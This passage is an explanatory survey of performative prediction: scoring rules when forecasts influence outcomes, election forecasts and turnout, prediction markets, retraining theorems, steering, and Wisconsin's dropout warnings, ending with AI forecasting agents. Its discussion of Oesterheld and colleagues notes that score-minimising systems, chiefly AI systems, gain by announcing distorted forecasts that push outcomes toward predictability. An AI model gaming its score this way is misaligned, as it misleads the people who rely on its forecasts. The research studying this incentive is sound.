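The algebra works only if p stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly. Most later work on scoring makes it without comment.

Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 0.3 plus half the announced probability, because donors and volunteers prefer a likely winner. If the forecaster announces 60%, the chance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 60%, so the forecast is correct. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100%, the chance rises to 80%, so the forecast is wrong. But it scores 0 in the 80% of cases where the candidate wins and 1 in the other 20%, and its average of 0.20 is better than the correct forecast's 0.24 because lower scores are better.

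The forecaster gains because the forecast changes p, so the term p(1 − p) is no longer fixed. That term is largest when a race is even and shrinks as the result becomes more certain, so a forecaster can improve the score by making the race more lopsided. In this example the expected score is 0.30 − 0.10f, which improves by 0.01 for every extra 10 points of announced probability. If the candidate's chance were instead 0.2 plus half the announced probability, a forecast of 40% would be accurate, but the forecaster would score best by announcing 0%, which would leave the candidate with a 20% chance. A calibration check could show that the 100% and 0% forecasts are wrong, since candidates given a 100% chance would lose a fifth of the time, but it would take many elections.

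The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If the true chance is 0.48 plus a fifth of the announced probability, announcing 60% again produces a true chance of 60%, but the best-scoring announcement is about 63%, which produces a true chance of 61%.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied strictly proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to an honest forecast when the forecaster can't influence the event. They proved that for every such rule, there is a response function (the event's chance given each announced probability) under which the best-scoring announcement doesn't match the chance it produces, even though exactly one announcement would. For smooth rules and response functions drawn at random, the best-scoring announcement almost never matches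 the resulting chance. They also showed that under the Brier score with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring announcement misses the true chance by at most the slope of the response function times the announcement's distance from 50%. If ten extra points of announced probability never change the chance by more than two points, the error can't exceed ten points.

For two outcomes, some rules bring the best announcement as close to the truth as the designer likes. The designer needs to know only how steep the response function can be. One way is to make the penalty for a small error grow as e^(Kf), where f is the announced probability and the designer chooses K. The gap between the announcement and the truth is then at most the response function's maximum slope divided by K.

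With a slope of 0.5, setting K at 10 keeps the gap within 5 percentage points, but a small error is penalized about five times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Keeping the gap within 1 point requires a K of 50, which raises that ratio above 4,000. A forecaster paid this way would have almost no reason to be careful about close races. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule that keeps the gap small penalizes errors this unevenly.

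With three or more outcomes, such as a race between several parties, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the announced and true probabilities as small as the designer likes, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. In a simulation of 948 random response functions with five outcomes under the Brier score, the square root of the summed squared gaps averaged 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found simple rules that discourage manipulation in a model that also allows for audits of the forecaster.

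Nobody pays election forecasters by Brier score, and one who deliberately announced 100% for a close race would risk their reputation. The incentive to make such a forecast matters more for systems built to minimise a score such as the Brier score, and Oesterheld and colleagues were thinking mainly of AI systems.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In the example above, the forecast of 60% came true despite its influence. Morgenstern had argued that influential public forecasts were bound to fail, but two papers in 1954 gave conditions under which they could succeed. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices. Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts, and considered that a forecast that a candidate is ahead might win the candidate votes (a bandwagon effect) or lose the candidate votes (an underdog effect).

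Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. With a bandwagon effect, each percentage point above 50% in the published forecast might add 0.2 points to the candidate's share. Publishing 54% would then produce 54.8%, but publishing 55% would produce exactly 55%. With an underdog effect of the same size, publishing 54% would produce 53.2%, and a forecast of about 53.3% would come true.

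The theorem holds that such a forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing of a square, with the published forecast, from 0 to 100%, along the bottom and the resulting outcome, also from 0 to 100%, up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks the forecasts that come true. At the left edge the forecast is 0%, and the outcome can't be lower, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100%, and the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pencil must therefore touch the diagonal. If many of a party's supporters stayed at home as soon as its forecast rose above some threshold, the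 curve could jump from above the diagonal to below it, and there might be no correct public forecast.

The theorem does not give forecasters a way to find the point where the lines meet. A traffic analyst can look for it by broadcasting a different number every morning and watching the result, but an election happens only once, with candidates and issues that never recur in quite the same form.

Nor does it guarantee that a correct forecast is a good one to publish. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the paper announces a probability f, the true probability becomes

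R(f) = f − 1.5 (f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, so the newspaper would be perfectly calibrated with any of them. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, but depositors would much prefer 10%. Similarly, a strong enough bandwagon effect could make either of two forecasts correct in the same election, each with a different winner, so a forecaster could decide who won by choosing which accurate forecast to publish.

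Some philosophers have doubted that Simon's proof settles much, partly because votes come in whole numbers and cannot vary continuously. In a large electorate, though, this makes the forecast wrong by no more than a rounding error. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the better objection that the theorem applies only if people respond to forecasts in a stable and regular way, which mathematics can't establish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

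Forecasts matter in elections only if voters respond to them strongly enough, and researchers disagree about how strongly they do. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. If both occur in the same electorate, they may largely cancel out.

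### Win probabilities and turnout

Forecasts can also affect whether people vote at all. In a standard model from political science, a person votes if

P × B + D > C

P is the person's perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if their side wins, D is their sense of civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. A lopsided forecast lowers P. Westwood and colleagues suspected that win probabilities make races look more lopsided than the same information given as vote shares, and they tested this in two main experiments.

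In one experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a projected vote share for that candidate of between 45% and 55%, the equivalent win probability of between 13% and 87%, or both. On average, people who saw a 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Nearly 9% of those who saw only a win probability gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share. Most people know how to act on a chance of rain because they have heard such forecasts all their lives, but they have little experience with a candidate's chance of winning.

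About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. People can say this without giving anything up, so the second experiment charged them to vote. The researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random.

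Players voted less as the forecast win probability moved away from 50%. At 70 to 30, turnout was 3.4 points lower than at even odds (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 90 to 10 it was 6.9 points lower (3.6 to 10.2). The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but the estimates per point were similar. Turnout fell by 0.17 points for each point of win probability away from 50%, and by 0.13 for each point of vote share. The vote share never moved more than 10 points from 50%, so a real effect would have been small and hard to detect. Win probabilities may discourage voters mainly because a narrow lead in vote share becomes a much larger lead when expressed as a chance of winning.

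The players were not simply maximising their winnings. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid off only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. If 32 other players chose sides at random, the chance of an exact tie would be 14%. The researchers also told another 238 people group sizes ranging from about 32 to 512, and the size made no difference. Westwood and colleagues concluded that people go by a rough sense of whether their vote could matter. This is some reason to expect a similar reaction in a national election, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is close to zero.

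There are also good reasons to expect a weaker effect in real elections. The players had no party loyalty, no canvassers visited them, and they saw the forecast just before they chose. The strongest supporters of a real candidate tend to vote whatever the odds. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that the game did not measure actual voting and call for field experiments.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Turnout fell by 12 percentage points in French overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out, but exit polls are closer to a final result than forecasts are. Telephone calls telling Americans that polls showed a close race raised turnout, while postcards with similar messages had no effect. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. The gap remained after adjustment for past voting, but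 people who care less about politics may be both less likely to vote and less aware of how close a race is.

A forecast can change the winner only if it discourages one side more than the other. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. In an evenly divided state, a forecast that kept 2% of one candidate's supporters at home would move the margin by about a point, enough to reverse either result. The margin would not change if the forecast kept equal numbers at home on both sides, and players in the game reacted about equally whether their team was ahead or behind.

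Westwood and colleagues nevertheless suspect that forecasts had a one-sided effect in 2016, because win probabilities appeared mostly in media with liberal audiences and more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast*, a reply to criticism from the forecasting site, they conceded that their work could not definitively show whether forecasts were decisive.

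Officials may also have reacted to the forecasts. The FBI's director, James Comey, later said that when he told Congress he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails, he was certain she would win. The Obama administration reportedly kept its response to Russian interference muted partly because it was confident of her victory. In both cases the forecast may have been self-defeating, although the officials' confidence could just as easily have come from ordinary polls as from published win probabilities.

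### Prediction markets in 2024 and 2026

Since 2024 many people have taken win probabilities from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins. A price of 60 cents roughly corresponds to a 60% chance. Traders traded about $3.6 billion on the 2024 presidential race at Polymarket and more than $250 million at Kalshi, its regulated American rival, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Sataua (2026) reported in *Most Americans oppose election betting* that television networks were adding market odds to their coverage before the 2026 midterms.

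In principle, a market can avoid the perverse incentive in the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if each trader has little influence, the price settles near a probability that remains accurate after publication, because no single trader can profit by moving the price. Many election markets don't meet that condition. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), an analysis of betting on the midterms, found that the top 1% of bettors accounted for 68% of the volume and that ten accounts made 17% of it. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* adds that 87% of the markets had less than $10,000 in bets or depended on very few traders. In markets this thin, somebody who holds a candidate's contracts can push up the displayed odds with a small purchase, and will gain if donors then take the candidate more seriously. ACDC warns of effects on fundraising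 and news coverage, and possibly on voters.

Market prices can also respond to published forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial counts incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues attribute this to traders following the forecast. Because the partial counts were public, some traders may have misread them independently.

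There is less evidence that voters follow the markets. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, in which market odds changed people's views of which candidates were electable. That could matter in a party primary, where many voters want a nominee who can win, but people can change their view of a candidate's chances without changing their vote.

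Donors and party leaders probably react more strongly. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a public price helps them coordinate because each can see what the others are likely to believe. After Joe Biden's poor debate on 27 June 2024, the Polymarket odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. He withdrew in July, but the debate itself had alarmed his party, and Nechepurenko does not claim that the odds caused the alarm. He also notes that some price changes last longer than others. Donald Trump's odds of winning the election rose 11 points after the debate, but four hours later they were only 2 points above their earlier level. They rose by about the same amount after the attempt on his life on 13 July and stayed there. Nechepurenko expects lasting changes to influence donors more, but he did not measure donations.

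He also cites a comparison of the 2024 markets in which the most visible one, with the deepest trading, was the least accurate. *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* (Kennard, 2026) reports that some campaign professionals similarly advise against trusting the markets.

Campaigns have also tried to use forecasts to create the support they describe. In 2026 several Democratic campaigns promoted unreliable polls that showed their candidates surging, to attract donors and scare off rivals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The tactic assumes a bandwagon effect, but Francesca Hong had a commanding poll lead in one Democratic primary that David Crowley narrowly won. The newspaper adds that prediction markets give people a financial reason to publish fake polls, since traders can profit from the price change a poll causes. Forecasters who combine polls would then have to screen out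 those published only to move a price.

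## The general theory of predictions that change their target

Election forecasters usually publish one number for everybody. A bank or a school system uses a model to make a separate forecast for each person, and its response to that forecast can change what happens to them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such models, which also covers single public forecasts.

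Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the fixed data source of standard machine learning with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Using the model can change the outcomes in the data, as when the lender's higher interest rates cause defaults. It can also change the inputs, as when loan applicants learn that the model counts open credit lines and close some before they apply. The response function R(f) is the special case with one forecast and one outcome.

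### Stable and optimal models

Write L(θ, φ) for the average error of model θ on the data that result from using model φ. A model θ* is performatively stable if

L(θ*, θ*) ≤ L(θ, θ*) for every other model θ

so no other model fits the data from θ* better. A model θ* is performatively optimal if

L(θ*, θ*) ≤ L(θ, θ) for every other model θ

so no other model would have a lower error once it was in use itself.

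An organisation can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on data it already has and seeing whether the parameters change. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that it is much harder to certify that a model is optimal, because the organisation would have to know what data every other model would have led to.

### Retraining

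Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the latest data, put it into use and repeat. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that an outcome equals 10 plus b times the forecast, and that a forecaster first announces 0 and then retrains by announcing the latest outcome each time. If b is 0.5, the forecasts go 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and settle at 20, because the gap to 20 halves every time. If b is −1.5, a forecast of 4 would come true, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. But retraining goes 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 and never reaches 4, because the gap to 4 grows by half and changes sign each time. The traffic analyst's broadcasts of 80, 50 and 65 were approaching 60 because b was only −0.5 in that case.

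The general theorem replaces b with three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes: if two models' parameters are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of data by the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. The convexity γ is the least amount by which the slope of the error must grow for each unit the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness β is the most that this slope can change when a data point or the model moves by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

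ε < γ/β

For squared error γ and β are equal, so in the example the condition is simply that b lies between −1 and 1.

To see why the theorem holds, let G(θ) be the best fit to the data from θ, so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Take a second model φ. The data from θ and φ differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the slope of the error at any given point differs between the two sets of data by at most βε times that distance. At G(φ), the slope on φ's data is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε|θ − φ|. But θ's data have their best fit at G(θ), and convexity makes the slope at G(φ) at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Together,

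|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − φ|

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Each retraining step therefore changes the model less than the one before, and the sequence converges. Retraining can't leave two different models unchanged, because it would also have to bring them closer together.

The ratio also determines how quickly retraining approaches the stable model. At 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to it by a factor of a thousand. At 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, or more than 16 years for an organisation that retrains every quarter.

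Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the error is a straight line instead of a curve, so the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range. With each retraining, the fit then jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people react.

### Stronger reactions

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found a way to make retraining settle when reactions are strong. He adds a penalty for large forecasts, which statisticians normally use for a different purpose, to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of size δ, the example becomes

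next forecast = (10 + b × forecast) / (1 + δ)

With b at −1.5 and δ at 1, the forecasts go 0, 5, 1.25, 4.06 and settle at about 2.86. The penalty makes that forecast wrong, since announcing it produces an outcome of 5.71. But anyone who knows b can convert 2.86 into the correct forecast of 4.

Hardt also showed that the forecaster can work out b without waiting for retraining to settle. In the unpenalised sequence 0, 10, −5, the first change is +10 and the second is −15, so b is −15/10 = −1.5. The fixed part of the outcome is 10, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 + 1.5) = 4. Two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable forecast, even though more rounds would move the forecasts further away from it.

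The shortcut depends on nothing else changing between rounds. If the fixed part rises from 10 to 12 after the first round, the forecasts go 0, 10, −3. The forecaster would estimate b at −1.3 and announce 4.35, but the correct forecast is now 4.8.

Hardt's main example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the promising ones more prominently. The fixed part of the outcome could be the video's quality, and b the extra viewing that comes from promotion. If b is the same for every video, the settled forecasts are proportional to quality, however strong the effect of promotion. If b varies, a worse video can settle at a higher forecast. With δ at 2, for example, a video of quality 10 that gains nothing from promotion settles at 3.3, while one of quality 5 with b at 2.5 settles at 10. Hardt's formulas allow b to vary, but the site would have to estimate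 it separately for each kind of video to find out which videos are good.

### Stable models with large errors

When the outcome is 10 plus b times the forecast, the stable forecast is also optimal because it is exactly right. Stable and optimal models differ when the forecast affects how predictable the outcome is, or when the model is too simple to be right about everybody.

In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, with numbers filled in, customers fall into two groups, X = +1 and X = −1. The announced chance that a customer will buy something is 0.5 + θX, and the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1X + 0.3θX. The stable θ is 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. The forecast for the first group is then 64.3%, 64.3% of them buy, and the average squared error is 0.230. The optimal θ is 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The forecast for the first group is then 75% and only 67.5% buy, but the error falls to 0.225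 because the larger forecast has made customers more predictable. Election forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate when a candidate's chance of winning is 0.3 plus half the announced probability.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the error of a new model θ that replaces an old model φ into two parts:

L(θ, θ) = L(θ, φ) + [L(θ, θ) − L(θ, φ)]

Reducing the first part is learning, in the usual sense of fitting existing data. Reducing the part in brackets is steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the customer example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the error on existing data from 0.230 to 0.241, so an analyst who tested the new model on that data would have rejected it. Steering then lowers the error by 0.016, which more than offsets the increase.

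Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never contradict it. Stability can still be a reasonable aim when people react weakly. For a convex loss, a stable model is at most a distance of 2Kε/γ from an optimal one, where K is the most the error can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Steering people towards a forecast can also be a bad aim, because squared error is zero whether everybody graduates as forecast or everybody drops out as forecast. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that minimising the error after deployment can select more biased estimates than ordinary fitting, and can push the average outcome towards an extreme. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that the loss can also reward good outcomes, so a school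 system could include graduation itself in the score. Somebody would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each extra graduate, which statistics can't settle.

### Reactions that jump

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. This assumption fails whenever people act on a cutoff, for example when a counsellor helps every student whose forecast is below some number. The 1954 theorem also assumes there are no such jumps in how people respond.

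Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an extreme case where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. A forecast that starts at 0 and is repeatedly retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, because none equals the outcome it produces. The forecast with the smallest squared error is ½, even though the outcome is always 0 or 1.

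Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoided the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several forecasts. Game theorists had solved Morgenstern's puzzle about Holmes and Moriarty in the same way, by having each man choose his station at random. Perdomo proved that suitable random forecasts can pass a set of statistical tests whatever the response function looks like. Each test requires that

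the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to 0

x describes the person, p is the forecast, y is the outcome, and c is a weighting that the forecaster must fix in advance. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, it does so for girls only. If c equals p, errors on high forecasts count for more. The guarantee covers any finite list of such weightings that stay between −1 and 1 and vary continuously with the forecast. It does not cover a test that uses only forecasts above 50%, because that weighting jumps from 0 to 1. By his formula, a forecaster with ten tests and 100,000 observed outcomes can be 95% sure that every average is within about 0.04 of zero.

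The method treats the population as an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, because forecasts that pass the tests against such an opponent will also pass them when people merely react. It adds up past errors, weighted by how similar each past case is to the new one, and picks a forecast that keeps the total from growing in either direction. For later cases, it uses a rule drawn at random from those it used on earlier cases.

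A forecaster can pass the simplest test, which only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome, with forecasts that are individually useless. The method announces 100% whenever the outcomes so far add up to at least as much as the forecasts, and 0% otherwise. The two averages end up almost equal.

Longer lists of tests rule out that trick but don't guarantee useful forecasts. In Perdomo's counterexample, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a slightly higher number can make the failure on any of the continuous tests as small as they like by moving the second number closer to 50%. Only a test fine enough to separate the two forecasts would show that each is off by one percentage point,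 in opposite directions.

These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. The forecaster always announces about 50%, the event happens half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible. Always announcing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and always announcing 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would reduce the error to 0.01.

Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass a suitable list of these tests are performatively stable. His result applies only to forecasts that affect outcomes, so it does not cover applicants who change the information they report.

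### Results from 2026

Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed that limit in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They use regret, the total error of a sequence of models minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Many common training methods keep average regret per round close to zero, even when an opponent chooses the data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if an organisation runs such a method and then picks at random among all the models it used, the mixture is stable, however people react.

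In the extreme case above, one such method is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the forecasts go 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and close in on ½, which is also optimal. Farina and Perdomo stress that stability and optimality don't always coincide. They also cite a proof that, when reactions are strong, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Mixtures avoid that difficulty, but they can give two identical students different forecasts at random.

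The remaining obstacle is the number of models the organisation must deploy. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. With the methods just described, making the mixture 100 times closer to stability takes about 100 times as many deployments for the best-behaved errors, and 10,000 times as many for others.

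In a later 2026 paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the same two researchers cut the number to roughly

d × log(1/τ)

where d is the number of parameters and τ is the remaining distance from stability. Going from a τ of 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of deployments. Each deployment shows in which direction the error falls on the data that model produced. The organisation uses this to rule out part of the remaining range of models, deploys one from the middle of what is left, and repeats. It then calculates how often to use each of the deployed models, without any further deployments. If reactions are weak enough for the old theorem, the average of the models is itself a stable model.

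Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better when τ is small, which makes the result less encouraging for large models. Ignoring constants, a model with 50 parameters and a τ of 0.01 needs about 230 deployments, or nearly eight years' worth for a platform that makes 30 a year. The theorem also requires the error to be convex, which it generally isn't for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo found a non-convex case in which no mixture comes close to stability.

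### Estimating a forecast's effect

All these methods look for a stable model without estimating how strongly people react. An organisation that wants to know whether its forecasts help must estimate that reaction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when ordinary records are enough to do so.

It must first record the forecasts. Many data sets hold people's characteristics and outcomes but not what the model predicted for them at the time. Suppose that each outcome includes α times the forecast the person received. A model that fits the old data perfectly will have an extra squared error under a new model of

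α² × (average squared difference between the new and old forecasts)

If α is 0.5 and the forecasts typically differ by 10, the extra error is 25, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

Recording forecasts is often not enough to show how they affect outcomes. Suppose a model always forecasts 2x for a person with characteristic x, and the outcome is always 3x. The outcome may be 3x whatever the forecast, or it may be x plus the forecast. The records fit both explanations equally well, but if a new model forecasts 4x, the outcome will be 3x under the first and 5x under the second.

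Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the effect of a forecast can be separated from the effect of the characteristics it is based on. Forecasts may contain some randomness, so that similar people receive different ones. The model may be more complicated than the direct link between characteristics and outcomes, so its extra complexity shows up in the outcomes only if the forecasts affect them. Or the forecasts may come in a few categories, such as high and low risk. People near the boundary are almost alike but receive different forecasts, so a jump in outcomes there points to an effect. In each situation, analysts can train an ordinary model that takes the forecast as one of its inputs. The method assumes that a forecast affects only the person it is about, which would be wrong if a burglary forecast led burglars to move to the next street.

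A school system could make warnings for all its schools but send them to only a random half, which combines a silent test with an ordinary trial. The difference in graduation rates between the two halves would measure the effect of sending the warnings, but not how outcomes change with the forecast value announced. To measure that, the system would have to vary the forecasts themselves, for instance by adding small random amounts.

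Such a trial needs about 13,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 90% to 91%. It needs more if whole schools are randomised, because students at the same school tend to have similar results. Withholding warnings is also hard to justify if officials already believe the warnings help.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023 without such a trial. The system used more than 40 characteristics to estimate the dropout risk of students in grades 6 to 9, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each student's name green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023).

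*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the study could not rule out no effect. Farina and Perdomo later cited it as evidence of a jump in graduation at the warning cutoff, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

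Nobody knows why the effect was so small, if there was one. The state gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Schools may have ignored the lists or acted on them in ways that didn't help.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed a forecast for each student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as well and would be easier to act on. In the version of the study published in 2025, the researchers argue that this would hold even if the individual forecasts were highly accurate and effective help existed.

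### The cases compared

Wisconsin's warnings and the earlier cases raise different problems, as the table shows.

| Case | Does the mechanism fit? | Does using the forecast change the records? | Does it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural aftershocks | Yes | No | No |
| Earthquakes caused by injection | Only if the model includes pumping | No | Yes, when operators change their plans |
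| Burglary forecasts used by police | Partly; long-run crime rates account for much of the skill | A little for burglary, potentially a lot for drug crime | Perhaps; the measured drop could be chance |
| Epidemic projections | Yes for the disease, often not for people's contacts | Possibly, through more testing | Probably, mainly through policy |
| Facebook's predicted collapse | No; the equations make decline inevitable | No sign of it | No sign of it |
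| Google's flu estimates | Only while people's search habits stayed the same | Not shown; news and search suggestions did change searches | No sign of it |
| Economic models | For policies close to past ones | Little evidence | Yes, through policy; researchers dispute the size |
| Market models and published predictors | Partly; estimates of triggering vary widely | Yes; trades based on forecasts enter the price data | Yes; returns fell after publication |
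| Election forecasts | The scoring assumes that the forecast has no influence | Possibly, when campaigns publish polls to shift forecasts | Yes in a voting game, unclear in real elections |
| Wisconsin's dropout warnings | Yes; it ranked students accurately | No; schools record every student's result | A little or not at all |

Performative prediction deals mainly with the last two columns. The distribution map includes changes in the records as well as the outcome, so a model of recorded crime could be stable only because patrols keep finding crime where it sends them, as in the urn model of policing. Retraining can't reveal that error, because a stable model already fits the records.

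### Where the theory fits badly

The distribution map does not depend on history, so a model put into use today and again in five years must lead to the same data both times. But many effects build up slowly. A student labelled high-risk at 12 may still be affected at 18, and workers take time to learn that a government has changed its policy on inflation, as Lucas argued.

Slow reactions can make retraining look safer than it is. If the outcome starts at 0 and each month moves a tenth of the way towards 10 − 1.5 × the forecast, the forecasts go 0, 1, 1.75, 2.31 and approach 4 steadily, although the same reaction made retraining diverge when it was immediate. Anyone who applies Hardt's shortcut to the first three forecasts will estimate b at +0.75 and conclude that the forecasts are self-fulfilling. They would expect a forecast of 8, repeated every month, to produce an outcome of 7, but the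 outcome would drift down to −2.

Farina and Perdomo's regret result extends the theory to data that depend on every model used so far. It guarantees that no single model would have done better on the data that actually arose. A different sequence of models might still have produced better data, so a model that slowly drives customers away could meet the guarantee.

The theory covers people who adjust their applications to suit a known model, as long as they always respond to the same model in the same way. Adversaries, such as burglars who study how patrols move or campaigns that publish fake polls to shift an average, pose a different problem because they can change their methods whenever the forecaster does. Randomising helps, because an opponent can't exploit a choice the forecaster hasn't made yet. Perdomo's tests would still hold on average while forecasts were being made against such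 an opponent, but the random rule he derives from those forecasts is only sure to work if the response stays the same.

People may also stop trusting the forecaster. In the diverging example, few would still react after forecasts of 10, −5 and 17.5. Once they ignored the forecasts, b would drop to zero and the outcome would be 10 every time. Retraining would then make the forecasts accurate, which might restore trust and start the swings again. Steering is especially vulnerable to a loss of trust, because customers who learn that an announced 75% means 67.5% will discount it. A theory of trust would need a response function that depends on the forecaster's record, which a distribution map without memory cannot include.

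## AI forecasting agents

Developers build and test AI forecasting agents mostly on questions whose outcomes the forecasts could not affect, then offer the agents to people who will act on the answers. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with software that lets it search the web, read documents and return a probability. Some agents also trade on that probability. By late 2026 the best agents were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, which gives people more reason to act on the agents' forecasts.

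### From a question to a probability

An agent starts with a question that has a deadline and written rules for settling the answer, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. It writes search queries, reads the results, decides what is still missing and searches again. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes a typical run in which the agent makes 10 to 20 searches and page requests and reads 5 to 20 pages in full. The run takes five or six minutes and costs 15 to 50 cents.

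Larger systems divide the work among sub-agents, separate runs of a model that each research part of the question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how an agent from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The agent started three sub-agents within two minutes. After five minutes and $8, it gave an estimate of 7% and cited 212 sources. An agent from a rival company, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human expert estimated 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

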